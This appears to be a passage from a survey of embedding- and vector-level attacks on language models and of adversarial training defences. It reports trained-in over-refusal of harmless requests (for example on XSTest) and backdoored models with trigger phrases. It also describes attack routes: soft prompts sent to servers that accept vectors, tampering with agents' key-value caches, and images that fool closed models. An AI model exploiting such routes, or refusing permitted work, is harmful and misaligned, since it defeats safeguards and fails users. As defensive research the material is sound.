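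Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models. They optimized images to make the models answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were optimized against, including when eight were attacked at once. They had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or language model with the attacked ones.

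The exceptions were models closely related to the attacked one. When two models had the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, a picture made to attack one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model reached about 87.5%. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score close to the maximum. An attacker could do this against an application built on a known open model, but the makers of closed models don't publish close relatives for an attacker to use.

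Gupta and colleagues explain the difference between text and vectors with a simple model. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the internal vectors of the second are a rotated version of those of the first. Any text then has the same effect on both. An attacker who adds a vector δ to the internal state changes the first network's output by w·δ, where w holds the output weights. In the second network, the same δ changes the output by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the average share of the effect that carries over, ignoring its sign, is about

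√(2 / (πH)),

where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the opposite sign.

Some researchers argue that pictures behave like added vectors because each adapter encodes pictures in its own way. Their experiments fit this account. Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models worked up to 100% of the time on some of the 14 other models, but not at all on others. The formula treats networks as differing only by a rotation, and real networks differ by more than that, so it illustrates why transfer is hard but doesn't predict how often it will succeed.

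Pictures altered using open models do transfer to closed models when the aim is to change what the model recognizes in the picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures so that five open image models would represent each one like a different picture, the target. They changed no color value by more than 16, then asked closed models to describe the altered pictures.

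| Closed model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 55.7–61.4% |

An attack counted as successful if another model rated the similarity between descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture at 0.5 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.54, so many of the matches were only partial. On six slightly older closed models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defenses lowered it to 58.7%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar errors by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in their ordinary browser interfaces. For example, all three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

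This is compatible with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Separately trained encoders learn to recognize the same things, so if several of them represent a picture as a dog, another often will too. A hidden instruction instead depends on how one particular language model responds to unusual vectors. Making a model misidentify a picture doesn't expand the set of outputs it can produce, because a real photograph of a dog would lead to the same description. The attacker gains a picture that the model interprets differently from people, which could matter if the model moderates content or acts on screenshots.

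If the target picture contained a written instruction, a closed model might read and follow it. Jia and colleagues used ordinary photographs and asked only for descriptions, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

### Servers that accept vectors

Some software for running language models on servers lets users send vectors directly. In vLLM's documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to send a table of vectors in place of text and notes that these don't have to be the embeddings of vocabulary tokens. The operator has to switch the feature on. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests using the feature for vectors that a separate image encoder or retrieval system has already computed.

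Continuous reachability describes the risk when someone can use such an interface, but the risk also depends on how the input is assembled. In vLLM's interface for plain text completion, the caller supplies the whole input, including any system instructions and the markers that separate turns. The caller can therefore put any vector in the last position too and, by Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, can in principle produce any output vector there. In vLLM's chat interface, the server adds its usual markers after the user's vectors, so those vectors can influence the reply only through attention.

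NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes how Dynamo, the company's serving software, accepts vectors in place of text. Its introductory example sends ten random vectors to a Llama model. The documented checks cover the encoding, size and shape of the data, but not whether the vectors match any tokens. The 10 MB size limit allows about 600 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. If a request contains both text and vectors, Dynamo ignores the text, so a safety filter that reads only the text field would not check the model's actual input.

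NVIDIA says the feature can protect privacy because users can convert sensitive text into embeddings before sending it. This offers little protection if they are ordinary token embeddings, since anyone with the model's embedding matrix can look them up and recover the text. A server could use the same lookup to reject every vector that doesn't match a token. That would limit users to token prompts, but it would also prevent the uses that AWS suggests.

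vLLM can also accept precomputed vectors for images, audio and video. A client who sends these skips the encoder, so its limited range and the restrictions on pixels no longer apply.

The interface doesn't give users gradients, but many models that people run with vLLM have public weights. An attacker can optimize a soft prompt on a downloaded copy and send it to the server. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt may still work if the operator has fine-tuned the model privately.

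vLLM's documentation warns operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, but the reason it gives is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records a more serious flaw of this kind. In some versions of vLLM, a malformed table of vectors could corrupt the server's memory and potentially let an attacker run code on it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. This was an ordinary software bug and had nothing to do with how a language model responds to unusual vectors.

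### Agents that exchange vectors

AI agents working together on a task usually send each other text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on multi-agent systems, most of which exchange internal vectors instead, to save computation and preserve information that text would lose. In one system, CIPHER, the sender transmits weighted averages of token embeddings, the same kind of mixtures that relaxation methods search over. Other systems send vectors from inside the network or the whole key-value cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier positions at every layer.

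*KVMARK* (2026) describes how an agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's input itself. A cache gives an attacker even more freedom than a soft prompt because it contains vectors for every layer, as a prefix does in prefix-tuning. So when an outsider controls one of the agents or the connection between them, even continuous reachability for input vectors understates the risk.

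Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested such an attack on four cooperating agents, all running Qwen3-4B. They ran the system with and without malicious text and recorded how the text changed the agents' internal vectors. They then used these differences to compute vectors that would push the system toward wrong answers, and added them to caches in runs without malicious text.

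In the strongest case, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 87% to 3%. The malicious text alone had reduced it to between 21% and 35%, depending on which agent received it. On multiple-choice science questions, the added vectors lowered accuracy from 91% to as low as 0%. Random guessing would do better, and the researchers had excluded settings that mostly produced invalid output, so the vectors seem to have steered the agents toward wrong answers. However, the researchers chose the layer and strength that did the most damage, so the comparison doesn't measure how much more vectors can do than text.

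The attack also requires access to the agents' internal states, for example through a compromised server, so an outsider who can only send text to the first agent can't carry it out. The experiment measured wrong answers and did not test whether the agents would comply with harmful requests.

According to Liu's survey, *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) found that checking the agents' visible messages can't reliably detect such changes. Cryptographic checks can reveal whether a cache was altered in transit, but they don't help if the sender is malicious. Liu recommends sending a short readable message with the vectors and linking the two cryptographically. Most of the surveyed systems assume that the agents run the same model, and passing internal states between them requires full access to both. For now, this mainly concerns operators who run open models on their own machines.

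None of these studies or documents reports a real-world attack that used optimized vectors, images or audio. The evidence consists of documented features, a repaired software flaw and researchers' experiments, some of which were on live commercial models.

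## Training models to resist embedding perturbations

Every token prompt is also a soft prompt, so a model that refused a harmful request under every soft prompt would also refuse it under every token prompt. Developers can therefore try to defend a model by attacking it with vectors during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. Training needs thousands of attacks, and vector attacks take much less compute than token attacks.

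The argument requires the model to resist all soft prompts, but training covers only small changes to the embeddings of real requests. Even among those changes, it uses only the attacks that a short search finds.

### The objective and the radius

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, apply it to embeddings. Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request, h a harmful reply and s a safe one. The attack adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding at each position i and looks for

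δ* = the δ that maximizes log p(h | e + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε at every position.

The number ε is the perturbation radius, the farthest that any embedding may move. Training then changes the model's weights to minimize

log p(h | e + δ*) − log p(s | e + δ*) − log p(a | q),

averaged over the training data. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely under attack, and the second makes the safe reply more likely. In the third, q is an ordinary question and a its answer. Without this term, a model can learn to refuse everything. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the weights minimize a loss that the attack has made as bad as it can. In practice, ten gradient steps approximate δ*, so a worse perturbation may exist within the radius.

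Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. To see how small that is, suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and token B has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, about what Kielian and colleagues measured between ordinary tokens and their nearest neighbors. The distance between them is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89. With a radius of 0.1, every perturbed version of A used in training is at least 0.79 from B. Rescaling B could bring it no closer to A than 0.8.

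At such radii, the original request is generally the only token prompt inside the allowed region. A token attack that adds a suffix is even further outside the region, because it adds positions that the training prompt doesn't have. The subset argument therefore gives no guarantee against any token attack, and experiments are needed to determine whether the training helps.

### What training on embeddings achieves

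Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions of the method on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The first, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses the objective above. The second, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions because its loss keeps the model close to its original behavior. They compared both with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Each attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and the whole training took at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's.

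The saving in money is smaller. A later paper, *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), put the cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr at $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

CAT made all five models more resistant to token attacks on average. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded against two of them. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO withstood every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of 7%.

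Comparisons between methods can change from study to study. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. Dékány and colleagues tested released versions of both models and found nearly the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. One possible reason is the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message), because the R2D2 model's refusals depend heavily on whether it is present.

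The perturbations themselves seem to cause the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training on Gemma without them, its resistance didn't improve. Across variants of Gemma, the loss under vector attacks also correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99), although their p-value implies a sample of only four models.

Training against embedding perturbations can help even when no other token lies within the radius, because some vectors near a request may affect the model in much the same way as a distant suffix does. Khashabi and colleagues found that a small region can contain vectors with very different effects, using soft prompts that rounded to unrelated text.

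Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theory. They study a simplified transformer that sees N examples of a linear function and predicts the next value. An attacker may move M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of radius ε, the error under attack is at most of the order of

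(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given matrix, a larger ε lowers the upper bound on the error. Fu and Wang say that this clearly explains why the method works against text attacks. But the examples in their model are continuous, so the attacker changes them gradually and never swaps one token for another. Lowering the bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

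### The cost in ordinary use

Fu and Wang also ran CAT on six chat models with ε = 0.05. They measured how often GCG succeeded and how often a judge model rated the trained model's answers to ordinary requests above those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success, before and after | Answers preferred, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 91% → 16% |
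| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 3% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% → 18% | 64% → 42% |

Mistral became much harder to attack but also became a poor assistant. Fu and Wang propose an extra penalty that evens out the singular values. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference rate to 65% with little loss of resistance, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 30%.

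Multiple-choice tests barely detect this damage. They usually compare the probabilities of given answers without using the chat template, so a model can score well and still refuse most requests in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out this problem with R2D2. The model refused "Tell me a story" because its harmful training requests also began with commands like "Tell me", but it answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

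They therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones. In the tests by Dékány and colleagues, Zephyr trained with CAT answered 39 of them, while the R2D2 version answered 12. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests meant to provoke mistaken refusals, the CAT model answered only 51%, compared with 99% for the original Zephyr. How often a model trained this way refuses harmless requests thus depends greatly on the requests.

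### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbations to a model's internal vectors instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better because inner layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. In Llama 2 7B, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together and limited the size of the change at each layer separately. A small change to an inner layer may correspond to a large change at the input, so the method covers states that small embedding perturbations miss.

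The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B. The last column combines perturbations of the embeddings and the inner layers, so it doesn't isolate what the inner layers contributed.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

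On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. In its developers' own test, it hardly reduced compliance with harmless requests, which fell from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama 2 and from 100% to 99.8% for Llama 3. Dékány and colleagues again found a larger drop in compliance on XSTest, where a released Llama 3 model with latent training answered 64% of the requests and the original answered 98%.

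Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the method on backdoors, which is a closer test of the subset argument. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared. Each trigger is a token prompt known to work, but the defenders trained without using it. For one trigger, ordinary training raised the model's harmlessness score from −12.9 to −8.7, while latent training raised it to 2.7. Latent training helped with all five models, though not always completely. With another trigger, the score reached only about 0, compared with 3.9 when the trigger was absent. The defenders also knew roughly what kind of answer the triggers caused, which a real developer may not know.

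### Where training on vectors alone falls short

Dékány and colleagues argue that small perturbations around the original wording cover too little of what an attacker can write. Their method, MixAT, first paraphrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. It does this for half of the training batches and perturbs the original request in the others.

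They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, using direct questions and six kinds of text attack. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of these succeeded.

| Model | No defense | Vectors only (CAT) | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
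| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Training on vectors alone left most requests open to at least one attack, but the protection varied by attack type. On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%, but PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. The model resisted swapped tokens, even though they are far in embedding distance from anything in its training, and mostly failed against fluent rewording. A plausible explanation is that a GCG suffix leaves the original request in place for the model to recognize, while PAIR disguises it.

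Training on paraphrases alone did no better overall. Alternating between perturbed requests and unperturbed paraphrases also did worse than MixAT, with 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, differences of three and five requests out of 40. Models trained with MixAT also still refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, the models in the table answered 40% to 74% of harmless requests after MixAT, 42% to 52% after CAT, and 72% to 94% after training on paraphrases alone.

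#### A stronger test in 2026

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attacked such models with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it the opening of a harmful reply and had it write requests that would naturally precede that opening. This attack, called inpainting, broke every earlier defense they tried. They then used inpainting to generate 1,600 training requests and applied embedding perturbations to them. The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful behaviors.

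| Training | GCG | Many random variations | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Inner layers | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with added GCG suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated requests, no perturbations | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated requests with perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that vector training has its own effect. Adding perturbations reduced the success rate of random variations from 88% to zero and that of GCG from 20% to 8%. The protection against inpainting came from the generated requests, which isn't surprising, since inpainting had produced them. An attack that writes requests in some other way might succeed more than 36% of the time.

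Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to training that covers only a small region around each request. But when they removed the limit on the radius and restricted only the number of attack steps, their CAT model still failed on 88% of behaviors under inpainting. A larger radius lets the attack reach more vectors, but a short gradient search from a few fixed requests may never come near a natural rewording.

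Weighting the training examples differently can't supply missing wordings either. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples on which attacks do the most damage, but those examples still come from the same collection.

Judging whether a reply is harmful adds uncertainty to all these results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by studying models that score texts, such as search rankers. An attack succeeds if a bad text outscores a good one, which anyone can check. For models that score chatbot answers, an attacker using gradient-guided token swaps needed an average of 94 edits without special training, 123 after training on embedding perturbations, and 258 after training on token swaps, counting a failed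 attack as 512 edits. Training on embedding perturbations didn't reliably protect against inserted sentences. It also didn't make the models worse at their normal task, so the large drop in performance seen in chat models doesn't occur in every use.

### Unrestricted vectors as a standard

Some researchers test models against soft prompts of any size, not only small perturbations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used such an attack, among others, to test a defense that redirects the internal states behind harmful replies. The attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for a Mistral model and 9.6% for a Llama 3 model.

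The original rates were low mostly because the attack was weak. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a better search and reached 57% and 52%. When they also generated twenty replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates rose to 100%.

The argument for demanding this much resistance is that token search is weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated token attacks often fail even against undefended models and do worse than skilled people. Tests that use only these attacks therefore make models look safer than they are. Llama 2's apparent resistance to token search was misleading in this way, and the success of vector attacks against it was an early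 sign of the problem.

Che and colleagues provide some support for testing models with attacks stronger than text. In their experiments, fine-tuning a model tended to elicit at least as much harmful compliance as the best of five text attacks, so it gave a cautious estimate of how much text attacks could elicit. But they found no clear correlation across models between compliance after fine-tuning and compliance under the best text attack, and the result concerns fine-tuning more than soft prompts.

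Complete resistance may be impossible. Surjectivity suggests this when an attacker controls every input vector, but chat systems add fixed text, and for them impossibility is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note that attackers without limits can usually defeat any defense. They consider such attacks more useful for checking an evaluation than as a realistic threat. Schwinn and Geisler agree, and call the attack unrealistically strong for closed models because their users can't send vectors.

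An unrestricted soft prompt can contain the harmful text itself, so it is unclear what a model's failure to resist one shows. Training a model to resist such a prompt would mean training it not to repeat what it receives, which is a different goal from teaching it to refuse harmful requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the perturbation radius used in training Gemma from 0.00125 to 0.3, larger values made the model more resistant to GCG but lowered its scores on general knowledge.

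The unrestricted attack is useful for checking evaluations, since it exposed an overestimate that might otherwise have gone uncorrected. It is much less useful for choosing between models. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded on every request for Llama 2, Vicuna and a base version of Mistral with no safety training, so it couldn't distinguish defended models from undefended ones. Limiting the radius produces graded results, but Xhonneux and colleagues' evidence that these track resistance to text attacks covers only GCG and a handful of Gemma variants. The 88% failure rate under inpainting suggests that the results don't track resistance to fluent rewording.
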